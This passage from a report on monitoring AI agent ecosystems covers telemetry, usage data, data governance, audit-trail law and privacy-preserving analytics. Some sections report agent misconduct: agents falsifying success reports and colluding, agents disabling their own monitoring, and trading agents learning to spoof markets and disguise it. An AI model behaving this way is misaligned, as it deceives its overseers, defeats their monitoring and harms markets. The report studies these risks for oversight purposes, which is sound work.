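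The conventions are also unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that they had no official release as of 21 August 2026. *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (Groves, 2026) compares tools that produce such records and finds that several rename or drop standard entries, and one stores numbers as text. A wrongly named entry appears on a dashboard as zero, without an error message. If a software update renamed the entry for orders, a twin could wrongly show that thousands of agents had stopped buying.

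### Publishing only totals

A marketplace could ask for much less. Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, propose a minimal record called OAT-Lite, short for Open Agent Telemetry – Lite. At the end of each hour or day, an agent reports totals for every other agent it has called and every type of task:

- the number of calls and how many succeeded
- the sums of the scores for quality and risk, the waiting times and the costs
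- the reporting period, the caller's identity and a digital signature

Suppose a shopping agent reports that it called a price-comparison agent 40 times in an hour, that 36 of the calls succeeded, and that the waits totaled 80 seconds. The marketplace can calculate a success rate of 90% and an average wait of 2 seconds without seeing any of the requests. The price-comparison agent can confirm the number of calls.

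Krishanamachari and Rajesh designed the record for ranking agents by how often others choose them and how well they perform, and they tested the ranking only in simulation. A twin could use the same records to map which agents depend on which others, something no single company's log would show. But the records omit the model version and the prices agents saw. They also have no entry for a decision not to act, so an agent waiting for a lower price looks the same as one its user has switched off.

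The totals also change slowly, because each one includes earlier calls that count for less as they age. The recommended half-life is between one and seven days. With a one-day half-life, if an agent that has called at a steady rate stops at noon, its total at one o'clock will still be 97% of its noon level. An operator that knows the half-life can subtract the older calls, and a twin would have to do this before every update.

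### What one AI company can see

The most detailed of the usage studies discussed here, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), draws on two sources. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running code or sending a message) from the interface that other companies' software uses to access Anthropic's models. The second is sessions of Anthropic's own programming agent, Claude Code, and Anthropic can follow these sessions from start to finish.

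Users gave Claude Code more freedom as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong, instead of approving each step.

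A twin would therefore have to record users' experience along with their approvals. Suppose all of a platform's users are experienced and auto-approve 40% of their sessions. If an equal number of new users join, run as many sessions and auto-approve 20% of them, the average falls to 30% even though nobody has become more cautious. Claude Code's user base did double between January and mid-February 2026.

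The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, also rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The increase was smooth across model releases. Anthropic argues that better models alone would have caused sudden jumps, and that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements probably contributed. The 99.9th percentile fell somewhat after mid-January, perhaps because of the new users or because people returned from holiday to more narrowly defined work.

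The smooth rise is encouraging because recalibration can follow a parameter that changes gradually. But Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, which would spread any sudden jump over a week. Turn length also depends partly on the user, while an agent's reaction to a price depends more directly on its language model and so could change more abruptly.

Anthropic had Claude judge the context of each sampled tool call. Claude estimated that 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% had a person involved in some way, and 0.8% were irreversible. Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the true share may be below 73%. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, and finance and e-commerce each accounted for a few percent at most, so the study is much better evidence about programming agents than about agents that shop or trade.

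Anthropic describes several gaps in its data:

- **One provider.** The study covers only Anthropic's models, and people may use other companies' models differently.
- **No sessions for outside customers.** Anthropic cannot reliably link separate requests from a customer's software. A thousand tool calls could come from ten agents that made a hundred each or from a thousand agents that made one each.
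- **No view of the wider system.** A person may review an action after it leaves Anthropic's interface. Anthropic also could not tell whether the trades that Claude ordered were real or simulated, and it thinks many of the riskiest actions were tests.

A later study by Anthropic covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people up to April 2026, which extends the period but not the range of products. A marketplace's records could help fill the last gap by showing which orders went through, but only if the two companies could match their records.

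### Moltbook as a natural test

Anyone can read the interactions on Moltbook, the discussion site for AI agents, and an independent archive regularly copies its posts, comments and agent profiles. Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, used the archive to study 90,704 active agents and over 2.73 million interactions between 28 January and 20 February 2026. The archive covers the table's action and message rows better than any marketplace is likely to, so it shows what a twin would still lack if everything agents did in public were visible.

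Even the size of the population is uncertain. In *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, Li, Han and Zhang (2026) counted 175,021 agents over ten weeks, but only 79,643 of them posted or commented at least five times. If an agent stops posting, the archive cannot show whether it is still reading or its owner has shut it down.

The archive also does not record which language model each agent runs on, which makes it hard to measure how strongly agents influence one another. Yee and Koh traced the spread of ideas through phrases of two to five words that appeared in more than one agent's posts. One agent may have copied the phrase from another, but two agents with the same model may also have produced it independently. The difference matters for a twin because random errors in its state accumulate only when agents copy one another.

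The archive also doesn't show what agents read. Li, Han and Zhang write that there is currently no feasible way to log this. Yee and Koh found that each additional exposure to a phrase was associated with a 47% lower rate of adopting it, but exposure in these data can only be inferred from what others had posted.

Instructions and memory are also missing, because owners keep these files on their own machines. Agents' public descriptions of themselves are a poor substitute, and adding them did not help Li, Han and Zhang predict which forums an agent would join next. Simple methods based on forums' popularity or shared participants did better than methods that learned each agent's preferences. Unlike predictions for human users, these predictions also did not get worse over time. A twin could therefore probably forecast which forums will be busy without knowing much about individual agents.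 But if a vendor replaced a model, the archive would give no warning and would not show which agents were affected.

### Who is missing and who counts twice

A sample of accurate records can still mislead. Anthropic sampled tool calls, so agents that make many calls were overrepresented. Suppose 90 agents make 2 calls each and 10 agents make 100 each. The busy agents are 10% of the population but account for 85% of the calls. An analyst could correct this by weighting each sampled call by one divided by its agent's total number of calls, but would have to know which calls belong to the same agent.

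Recording a random sample of agents, rather than all of them, can miss the most influential ones. Yee and Koh placed 93.5% of Moltbook's agents in a low-activity group and classed only 66 as highly connected hubs. About half of random samples of 1,000 agents would contain no hub. An operator could record the most connected agents in full and sample the rest.

Some agents would not appear in any company's logs, because users can download a model and run an agent on their own hardware or a rented server. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could detect large deployments from the computing power they use, but small ones would escape notice. A marketplace could reject orders from unidentified agents, but the agents might then pose as human customers. Most agent orders on Forter's network already come through ordinary web pages.

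Other agents would appear more than once. *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) notes that several agents may share one device, while one agent may use several devices and sessions at once. Agents can also create sub-agents for single tasks. *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol, would give each one a new cryptographic key as its identity, so a twin that counted keys would overstate the population. Logging software can also add duplicates. Groves warns that add-on tools sometimes record an operation that the agent's software has already recorded, and Li, Han and Zhang had to remove repeated copies of posts from the Moltbook archive.

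Inconsistent identifiers also distort estimates of how many agents the logs miss. Suppose the marketplace's log contains 6,000 agents, a payment company's log contains 4,000, and 3,000 appear in both. If the two logs are independent samples of the same population, its size is about

6,000 × 4,000 / 3,000 = 8,000

If a third of the matching agents use different identifiers in the two logs, the operator finds only 2,000 matches and estimates 12,000 agents.

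False reports are harder to correct because someone may benefit from them. Krishanamachari and Rajesh expect some agents to exaggerate their successes, hide failures, call one another to appear popular, or return under a new identity after a penalty. They propose signing reports, having the agents that receive calls confirm how many they received, and randomly auditing 1–5% of the reported relationships in each period. A signature shows who sent a report but not whether it is true, and two colluding agents can confirm each other's invented calls.

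Audits work better against habitual cheating than against a single lie at a critical moment. If each hourly record has a 2% chance of being audited, an agent that falsifies one record every hour has a 97% chance of having at least one false record audited within a week. If it falsifies only one record, just before a crash, the chance is 2%.

Missing reports can be as misleading as false ones. Pathak and Jain trained a detector on the normal sequence of agents' reports, and it detected 92.3% of deliberate omissions. Its failures mostly involved behaviour absent from its training data, so it might do worst just after a model update. Agents have also interfered with their own monitoring, as OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

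Giving doubtful reports a larger error variance would not remove a bias they all share. To find such a bias, the operator has to compare the reports with records the agents and their owners do not control, such as completed payments.

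## Who would hold the data

Comparing agents' reports with payment records requires access to both, which usually nobody has. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that governing interacting agents requires ecosystem-level information that no single actor can obtain alone. A twin of one platform could run on that platform's records, but a twin of a whole ecosystem would need several companies to give their data to one holder, or at least answer that holder's questions.

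### Six possible holders

| Holder | What it can see | Reason to hide or misuse data | What a breach would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Requests to its own models from many companies' agents | Hiding faults in a new version; copying customers' ideas | Confidential text from thousands of businesses |
| Company that deploys agents | Its own agents, including instructions and memory | Hiding failures; steering users towards its partners | Users' goals, spending limits and account details |
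| Platform where agents meet | Every agent's actions on its own site | Hiding manipulation that earns it fees; favouring its own products | Sellers' orders and pricing |
| Cloud provider | Customers' use of computing power, and sometimes what they run | Learning about rivals; helping a government watch people | Systems of many unrelated companies |
| Regulator | Whatever the law makes companies send | Surveillance; hiding warnings it missed | All of the above, if it collects everything |
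| Independent trust or research body | Whatever members agree to share | Pleasing its funders | The same as for a regulator, perhaps with weaker security |

The companies that know most about agents also have the strongest commercial reasons to keep quiet. If a new model version made agents quicker to sell when prices fall, its developer could notice first, because it receives requests from agents at every broker that uses the model. Announcing the problem might drive customers away, so the developer might prefer to fix it quietly, and every broker's simulation would be wrong until it did.

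A regulator has no product to protect, but it could misuse the data in other ways. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents act for people in many areas of life, information about agents is almost the same as information about their users. Agents may be easier to watch than people, because their activity passes through a few deployers. A government that wanted to know who donates to an opposition party could ask one company for its logs.

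A trust has the least reason to misuse data. Chan and colleagues suggest a version in which users or their accountable representatives would decide how others may use the data. But a trust cannot force anyone to contribute. If the companies with the most erratic agents stayed out, the twin would underestimate how erratic the ecosystem is.

### Agents that no company deploys

Agents that people run themselves, or assemble from several companies' systems, have no single deployer to log what they do. Chan and colleagues consider two ways to reach such agents and worry that both would concentrate power.

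Cloud providers could ask customers with large deployments to prove that they identify and log their agents. But a handful of providers dominate the market, so monitoring their customers would mean monitoring much of society. Providers could infer sensitive facts about users, and could leak them if their security is poor.

If banks and marketplaces instead turned away agents without an identifier from a trusted deployer, this would push users towards certified deployers. Those deployers might log far more than necessary or serve some users badly, such as speakers of less common languages. Society would also depend more on a few companies. A rule meant to improve the twin's data could therefore leave more agents running on the same model, making a simultaneous sell-off more likely.

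Chan and colleagues suggest several remedies. Open-source software could let people attach identifiers to agents they run themselves, with an independent body to certify them. They compare this to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free security certificates to websites. Governments could limit the requirement to risky tools or to larger businesses. Courts could also consider a missing identifier when deciding who is liable for harm, as an alternative to blocking unidentified agents.

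They would also restrict what data each user can get. An operator forecasting hourly orders needs only totals. An investigator tracing a fraud may need named records, but might first have to show a compelling need or get an outside adjudicator's approval.

### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the main AI laws in the EU and the US states require companies to monitor their own systems, publish safety frameworks, undergo audits or report individual incidents. None gives anyone a continuous record of a whole agent ecosystem.

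| Law | Who must act | What they must do | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Monitor their own systems in use | Throughout each system's life |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The same providers | Report serious incidents | Within 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California SB 53 | Frontier AI developers | Publish frameworks; report critical safety incidents | Reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
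| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Publish frameworks; report critical safety incidents | Reports within 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Undergo independent audits | Every year from 2028 |

Article 72 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a rule for collecting data across AI systems. The amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires providers' post-market monitoring to include, "where relevant", an analysis of how their system interacts with other AI systems. But each provider analyses its own products and keeps the data. Authorities can demand documentation and the datasets used to develop a system from one provider at a time.

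The duty also has little effect yet. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* lists monitoring and incident reporting as in force since 2 August 2026. However, the monitoring is meant to check compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that lawmakers have postponed those requirements to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. The European Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is not due until September 2027. Many agents will fall outside the rules even after the requirements apply. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that agents are not automatically high-risk, and the Act's list of eight high-risk areas includes neither shopping nor stock trading.

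The US state laws would probably miss a crash in which thousands of agents each did what their users had asked. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, set out California's definition of a critical safety incident, which New York has adopted. It covers:

- theft or alteration of a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
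- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports the New York deadline, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois audits. An annual audit could show whether one developer tests new versions properly, but not how agents at different brokers are currently reacting to one another.

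Congress is considering several proposals, none of which is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies, and the MONITOR Act, a bill that would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Evaluators inside a company could learn of model changes in advance, which would greatly help a twin, but they still would not see what agents do on other companies' platforms.

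Gardhouse and colleagues suggest starting by having the EU's AI Office or another central body pool the information that companies already provide under the AI Act. Most of it describes systems before release or comes in periodic reports, so a modeller could use it to learn which agents exist but not what they are doing. The AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025. It would also need specialists, but its senior technical posts pay $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $241,000 to $422,000 at leading AI companies' European offices.

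### The Consolidated Audit Trail

US securities law compels regular reporting from an entire market. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) records orders for stocks and options across all US exchanges and brokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) mandated it in response to the 2010 Flash Crash, according to *Government in the Dark*, a critical article by SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association.

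Regulators had previously sent brokers questionnaires called blue sheets, first on paper and later electronically, and had used separate audit trails for different markets. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes combining these sources as cumbersome, time-consuming and prone to error. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, to plan a single system. It approved their plan in 2016, and they reported the system complete in July 2024, fourteen years after the crash.

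#### What it records

Brokers and exchanges report when an order arrives, where they send it, and whether anyone changes, cancels or executes it. Each firm uses its own order number, and the central system links these numbers so that regulators can follow an order from the customer's broker to the exchange that filled it. Under the SEC's Rule 613, reports are due by 8 a.m. Eastern Time on the next trading day. Operators could recalibrate a twin overnight with such data, but not during a crash that lasts minutes.

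When a Robinhood customer's AI agent buys a US stock, the order belongs in the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) like any other. But firms' reports to the CAT do not identify the language model behind the order or include trades that the agent considered and rejected. A modeller could use the CAT to see how the market moved, but not whether agents running on the same model had moved it.

The 2016 plan for the CAT expected about 14.6 trillion records a year. In 2024 the CAT took in 154 trillion events, more than ten times as many. The marketplace of 10,000 agents, with over 2 million interactions an hour, would produce about 18 billion interactions a year, about one for every 9,000 CAT events. Agents' records contain text and take up more space, but volume alone should not prevent a regulator from collecting them.

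#### Who pays

The SEC estimated in 2016 that the CAT would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The initial 2025 budget was over $248 million. The 2026 budget, set after the SEC dropped some requirements, is about $156 million, still almost three times the estimate.

The securities industry pays, and its members have fought over how to split the cost. In 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC order behind the funding model. The SEC issued another on 16 March 2026, and by 24 March a new challenge had reached the same court. A twin of agents would serve several industries at once, so AI companies, marketplaces and brokers would have even more to argue about.

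#### The dispute over personal data

The original plan required the CAT to collect customers' names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers. The SEC relaxed this requirement in stages, waiving social security numbers, full dates of birth and account numbers in 2020, and names, addresses and birth years of people in the US in 2025. In January 2026 it made these changes permanent and let the exchanges delete the customer details already in the system.

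Regulators can still follow one customer's trades across brokers, because the CAT gives each customer a coded identifier. They have to ask the broker for the customer's identity. A separate lawsuit disputes the SEC's authority to require the system at all.

SIFMA also objects to the SEC's use of CAT data in writing major new rules. Companies that supplied agent logs for fraud investigations could similarly object if a regulator later wanted to use those logs in a twin.

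#### Its current status

In August 2026 SEC chairman Paul Atkins announced a plan to rescind Rule 613 and move responsibility for the CAT to the SEC. In his letter, published as *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT* (2026), he expected the transition to last until late 2027. The SEC formally proposed the change in November. According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), the SEC would take over the CAT from 29 exchanges and associations, Congress would fund it, and firms would report substantially the same data as now. Comments are due by 25 January 2027.

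SIFMA had asked for much of this. In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, it blames the existing arrangement for insular decisions and large cost overruns. Evidently, giving competitors joint control of the data store did not make them trust it.

### Why sharing weather data is easier

Governments share weather observations under the World Meteorological Organization's Unified Data Policy, adopted in 2021. Members must provide certain core data free of charge and without restrictions. For its basic network, the organization calls for hourly readings from land stations no more than 200 km apart.

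The organization cannot fine a member that fails to meet its obligations, but better forecasts are a good reason to take part. Brokers get no such benefit from the CAT. They send in their data and pay for the system but cannot look at their competitors' records.

Agent logs are also more sensitive than weather data. A log can reveal how a company sets prices, whereas a country loses little by publishing temperature readings. A twin's operator could offer contributors forecasts in return for their data, as weather services do in effect, but competition law limits how detailed those forecasts could be.

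### The Agentic Regulator

Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, propose a system for finance that would give regulators a view across firms without sending them every record. It has four layers:

1. Software beside each AI model checks what goes in and out, and can intervene within milliseconds.
2. Each firm combines the reports from all its models with business data, such as how much its traders may hold.
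3. Regulators' software receives anonymised, aggregated streams from several firms, adds public market data, and looks for collusion or a build-up of risk.
4. Independent auditors check the firms and their controls.

Regulators could also send new limits back to the firms, whose software would have to enforce them. Information would then flow both ways, as in a digital twin. However, the third layer detects unusual patterns but does not simulate what will happen next, so someone would have to add a forecasting model.

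Kurshan and colleagues illustrate the design with spoofing, in which a trader places orders only to move the price and then cancels them. In earlier simulations, trading agents with no goal except profit learned to spoof on their own, and one model learned to disguise it as legitimate trading. Under the proposal, the first layer would discourage such behaviour in each model, the second would check for agents at one firm that spoof together, and the third would check for the pattern across firms. Researchers have tested some components in simulations, but Kurshan and colleagues present no test of the whole system.

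Anonymised totals would be enough for some purposes. Suppose four brokers each have 2,000 trading agents, 500 of them on the same new model version, and all the agents on that version start selling in the same minute. Each broker sees a quarter of its agents selling and cannot tell whether this is happening elsewhere. A regulator that receives counts of selling agents by model version sees 2,000 agents on one version selling together.

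The regulator could not use the same counts to detect a spoofer who places deceptive orders through one broker and profits through another. It would have to link individual records, as the CAT does.

### One store or many

The best argument for central collection is that it links records. The SEC calls the CAT the only source that gives regulators order-level information across markets. A central holder can also impose one format and notice when one company's data contradict another's. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) write in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* that collusion thrives where outside monitoring is weak or fragmented. They also note that regulators of wholesale electricity markets already screen bids and prices routinely.

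But pooled data can also help companies collude. Sellers who have quietly agreed to keep prices high need to know whether one of them is cheating, and detailed market data would let them check. In 2025 the European Commission fined the delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo a total of €329 million for a cartel that included exchanging commercially sensitive information. In an earlier case, it made container shipping companies stop announcing price rises they had not committed to, because the announcements let them signal to one another. A twin that competing marketplaces ran together would therefore be legally risky. A regulator could hold the data more safely if it did not publish forecasts detailed enough to identify individual sellers.

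Trade secrets are harder to protect, because the instructions a trading firm gives its agents may be its entire strategy. The firm would have to trust every employee and contractor with access to the store, and one successful attack could expose all its competitors' strategies along with its own.

One option is for each company to keep its own logs and answer questions from the twin's operator, such as "How many of your agents are waiting for a lower price?" Cryptography and added noise can protect the answers. Without a central store, thieves would have no single target and a government would have less material to search.

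Blue sheets worked similarly, and regulators moved to the CAT partly because combining different firms' data took too long and caused errors. Software could answer much faster than brokers did, but companies would have to define "waiting" the same way and still have the relevant logs. A company could also give a false answer, and the operator would have no records of its own to check it against.

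The CAT is now a compromise between the two. Trades go to a central store under coded identifiers, and brokers keep customers' names. Agents' records could be split the same way, with the central store holding model versions, actions and times, and deployers keeping instructions and memory. But coded identifiers would not make the store anonymous. Anyone who knew a few of a person's purchases and their times might be able to identify that person's agent and then see everything else it had bought.

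## Learning from usage data without exposing users

Correcting a simulation does not always require individual records. GenDA needed only totals for each district, and a marketplace could use counts from companies that keep their own logs. But a total can still expose a person, and preventing this removes information. The totals that AI companies already publish about their users' conversations provide some evidence on both problems.

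### How Clio turns conversations into totals

Anthropic built Clio to study how people use its chatbot, Claude, without staff reading their conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. Suppose a user names her village, mentions that her baby is due in March, and asks how to find out when the price of a certain pram drops below $200.

1. **Extract facets.** A language model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wants, and has instructions to leave out identifying details. Here it might write "wants to know when a baby product gets cheaper".
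2. **Cluster.** Software converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings have similar numbers, and groups those that lie close together. A large run can produce thousands of clusters.
3. **Drop small clusters.** Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. **Summarise.** A stronger model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
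5. **Audit.** Another model reads the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

Clio then sorts the clusters into broader categories. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices. At that rate, processing the marketplace's 2 million hourly interactions would cost nearly $1,000 an hour, so an operator would probably process only a sample.

To test accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct category out of 20, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy on artificial conversations about harmful topics was 84%. Staff also checked 200 real conversations and found 96% of the summaries accurate. Most errors were in long conversations, where the summary left out some of the user's requests. An agent's log can be much longer than a chat, so this weakness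 would matter more in a twin.

The privacy test used a language model to check 5,000 real conversations for information that could identify a person, a small group or an organisation. The model found such information in about 10% of the conversations, in about 1.5% after the first step, and in none of the final cluster descriptions. It had been right 98% of the time on a separate set of test cases, but it may have missed some identifying information here.

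### What followed

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and opened it to a few outsiders. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation group METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. The teams received cluster descriptions and counts but no conversations. METR's sample included conversations from before and after the release of a new Claude model, so that METR could compare usage. The partnerships began in February, and Anthropic published the first results in August. A twin would need the same comparison after every model swap, but much faster.

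The results also depend heavily on how researchers word their questions. If a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even when nothing went wrong. Such errors are hard to catch because nobody reads the underlying conversations. For a twin, a question about whether each agent was waiting for a lower price would need to allow the answer "cannot tell".

Tamkin and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 80,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, which found 25 broad categories of use. According to *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT used categories chosen in advance. Fixed categories give a twin counts that can be compared from week to week, but unlike Clio's clusters, they cannot reveal a new kind of behaviour.

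Anthropic's pilot and original study both excluded business customers and software that uses Claude through Anthropic's API. The results therefore provide little evidence about agents that other companies deploy, such as those in a broker's app.

### Why passing a test is not a guarantee

Before releasing the pilot's data, Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from it. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that the team identified nobody but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially.

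In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked their own copy of Clio, using invented medical conversations mixed with real public ones. An attacker who knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, and who could add conversations to the data, recovered the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases, with almost no wrong answers. The attack succeeded less often when Clio analysed more conversations at once. Automated privacy checks missed major leaks.

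Anthropic considers such an attack possible but too difficult to be worth the effort, because the attacker would not know a study's dates or questions in advance and the planted conversations would have to get through random sampling and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that wider access for researchers gives more people the knowledge and motive to attempt an attack. (Kairouz works at Google and helped design a competing system, Urania.) Anthropic's argument is reasonable for an occasional study but much weaker for a twin. A twin would repeat the same queries every hour, so there would be no dates to keep secret, and nobody could review each hour's output by hand before it was due.

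Clio's safeguards are empirical. They work as long as language models follow their instructions and no attacker finds a way around them. Tests cover only the attacks that somebody tried, and the next version of the summarising model might behave differently.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy replaces this kind of evidence with a mathematical limit on what a release can reveal. Take any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ by one record, and any set of possible results *E*. A method *M* is *ε*-differentially private if

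Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *E*] ≤ *e*^*ε* · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *E*]

The method has to use randomness, usually by adding noise. A smaller *ε* gives stronger protection, because the results then look nearly the same whether or not a given record is in the data. Some methods also add a small probability, *δ*, to the right-hand side.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that someone's agent is in a certain cluster. After a release with *ε* = 1, the attacker can be at most 73% sure. With *ε* = 0.04, the limit is 51%. These limits hold regardless of what else the attacker knows or how much computing power they have.

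To publish a count, a company can add noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. If one record can change the count by at most Δ, the noise needs a standard deviation of

√2 · Δ / *ε*

For a simple count, Δ is 1, so *ε* = 1 requires noise of about 1.4.

Anyone can analyse a released number without further privacy loss, so an operator can use it in any number of twin simulations. But each new release from the same records adds its own *ε* to the total.

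### The price of an hourly count

A twin needs repeated counts of waiting agents, and one user's agent may be included in every count. If the company keeps *ε* at 1 for the whole day, each of the 24 hourly counts gets 1/24 of it and needs 24 times as much noise as a single count with the full *ε*.

| Releases that share a total *ε* of 1 | Standard deviation of the noise | Relative to a cluster of 10,000 | Relative to a cluster of 20 |
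|---|---|---|---|
| One count | 1.4 | 0.01% | 7% |
| Hourly counts for a day | 34 | 0.3% | 170% |
| Hourly counts for 30 days | 1,018 | 10% | 5,100% |

For the marketplace as a whole, the noise in a day of hourly counts is small. It is 34 agents in 10,000, or about a third of a percentage point, whereas the survey in the earlier example had a standard deviation of 2 points. The operator also knows the variance of the noise exactly and can use it to set the gain. But when only 20 agents are on a new model version, the published count could easily be 50 or −10.

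A company could instead allow a fresh *ε* of 1 every day. The noise would stay at 34, but a regular user's total would reach 30 after 30 days. Since *e*³⁰ is about 10 trillion, the limit would then be so loose that it hardly restricted anything.

Running totals can need less noise. Suppose the operator wants the number of agents that have placed at least one order since midnight. An agent that orders at 1 a.m. is in every later total, so adding separate noise to each total would again require noise of 34 on each. But each agent makes its first order in only one hour, so the company can count the new agents in each hour, add noise of 1.4 to each count, and sum them. The noise partly cancels out, and after 24 hours it is only about 7.

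Tree-based mechanisms do even better over longer periods. They also publish noisy counts for blocks of two hours, four hours, eight hours and so on, then build each total from a few large blocks. For hourly totals over a year, the noise never exceeds about 71, whereas summing the hourly counts gives noise of 132 by the end of the year. This reduction in noise does not extend to the number of agents currently waiting, because the same agents are counted hour after hour.

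Another way to reduce noise is to cap how much each user can contribute, but a cap biases the result. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that automatically sets caps at about the 83rd percentile, which undercounts the most active sixth of contributors. On a site like Moltbook, that sixth would include the few highly connected agents that matter most.

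### Urania and its successors

Text is harder to protect than a count, because a summary can repeat anything in the conversations behind it. Google's *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) replaces each risky step in Clio with a differentially private one. It finds the cluster centres with a noisy method and adds noise to the cluster sizes before dropping small clusters. A language model then picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. A language model writes the summary from the most frequent keywords alone, without access to the conversations, so it cannot leak more than those keywords reveal even if it fails to follow its instructions.

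Liu and colleagues tested Urania on public chat data and measured how many of the topics found by a simplified version of Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries. The totals below add up the *ε* of each step, including the choice of keywords.

| Total *ε* | Share of topics that survived |
|---|---|
| No privacy noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the loosest privacy setting to 300 at the strictest. Even the strictest is weak by the formal definition, since an *ε* of 5 allows a result to be up to 148 times as likely with a person's conversation as without it. A language model still preferred Urania's summaries in 62–70% of comparisons, but it judged how well a summary fitted a conversation, so the comparisons don't measure how many topics were lost.

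More data can make a far smaller *ε* workable. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) applied Urania to 2.1 million conversations in which people used Google's Gemini to create or edit images. They published statistics on roughly 800 clusters with a total *ε* of at most 0.04. Random sampling helps keep *ε* low because any given conversation may well be left out of the sample. They dropped clusters with fewer than 50 conversations, and the noise ruled out precise comparisons of wording between categories.

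That limit applies to each conversation, not each user. For someone with 100 conversations in the data, the limit could be as high as 4. The difference would be greater for agents, which can have thousands of interactions a day. A twin would need to protect whole users and update the clusters as new conversations arrive, both of which Liu and colleagues list as open problems.

Clusters also hide how one attribute relates to another. An operator may know that 30% of agents are waiting and that 20% run on a new model, but not how much the two groups overlap. SHIP, a newer method from Google and the University of Virginia, turns each conversation into a row of categories and releases an artificial table with similar relationships between the columns. On public chat data, an AI model given only the released information answered factual questions about the dataset correctly 12.7 percentage points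 more often than when given the output of the best earlier method. Questions about long sequences in which users switch topics remained difficult.

None of this stops the company itself from reading the raw data. The system Cheu and colleagues describe also covers that risk. Phones encrypt their data and attach a list of permitted uses, and only approved programs in secure hardware can get the keys. Outsiders can inspect the code and verify that results leave the hardware only with differential privacy. The system also limits how often a program can use each upload, so an operator could not keep returning to last week's data to test new ideas about agents' behaviour. Google has used the system to find out what people record in its Recorder app. It does not yet prevent leaks through clues such as a program's timing.

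### Simulating without pooling the data

Secure multi-party computation lets several companies calculate a joint result from their data without showing that data to one another or to a central holder. Suppose companies A, B and C have 200, 300 and 500 waiting agents. Each company splits its number into three shares. It picks two at random and chooses the third so that the last four digits of the sum of all three give the true number.

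| | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A has 200 | 7,000 | 2,500 | 700 | 10,200 |
| B has 300 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,300 | 10,300 |
| C has 500 | 6,000 | 900 | 3,600 | 10,500 |
| Total | 14,000 | 7,400 | 9,600 | 31,000 |

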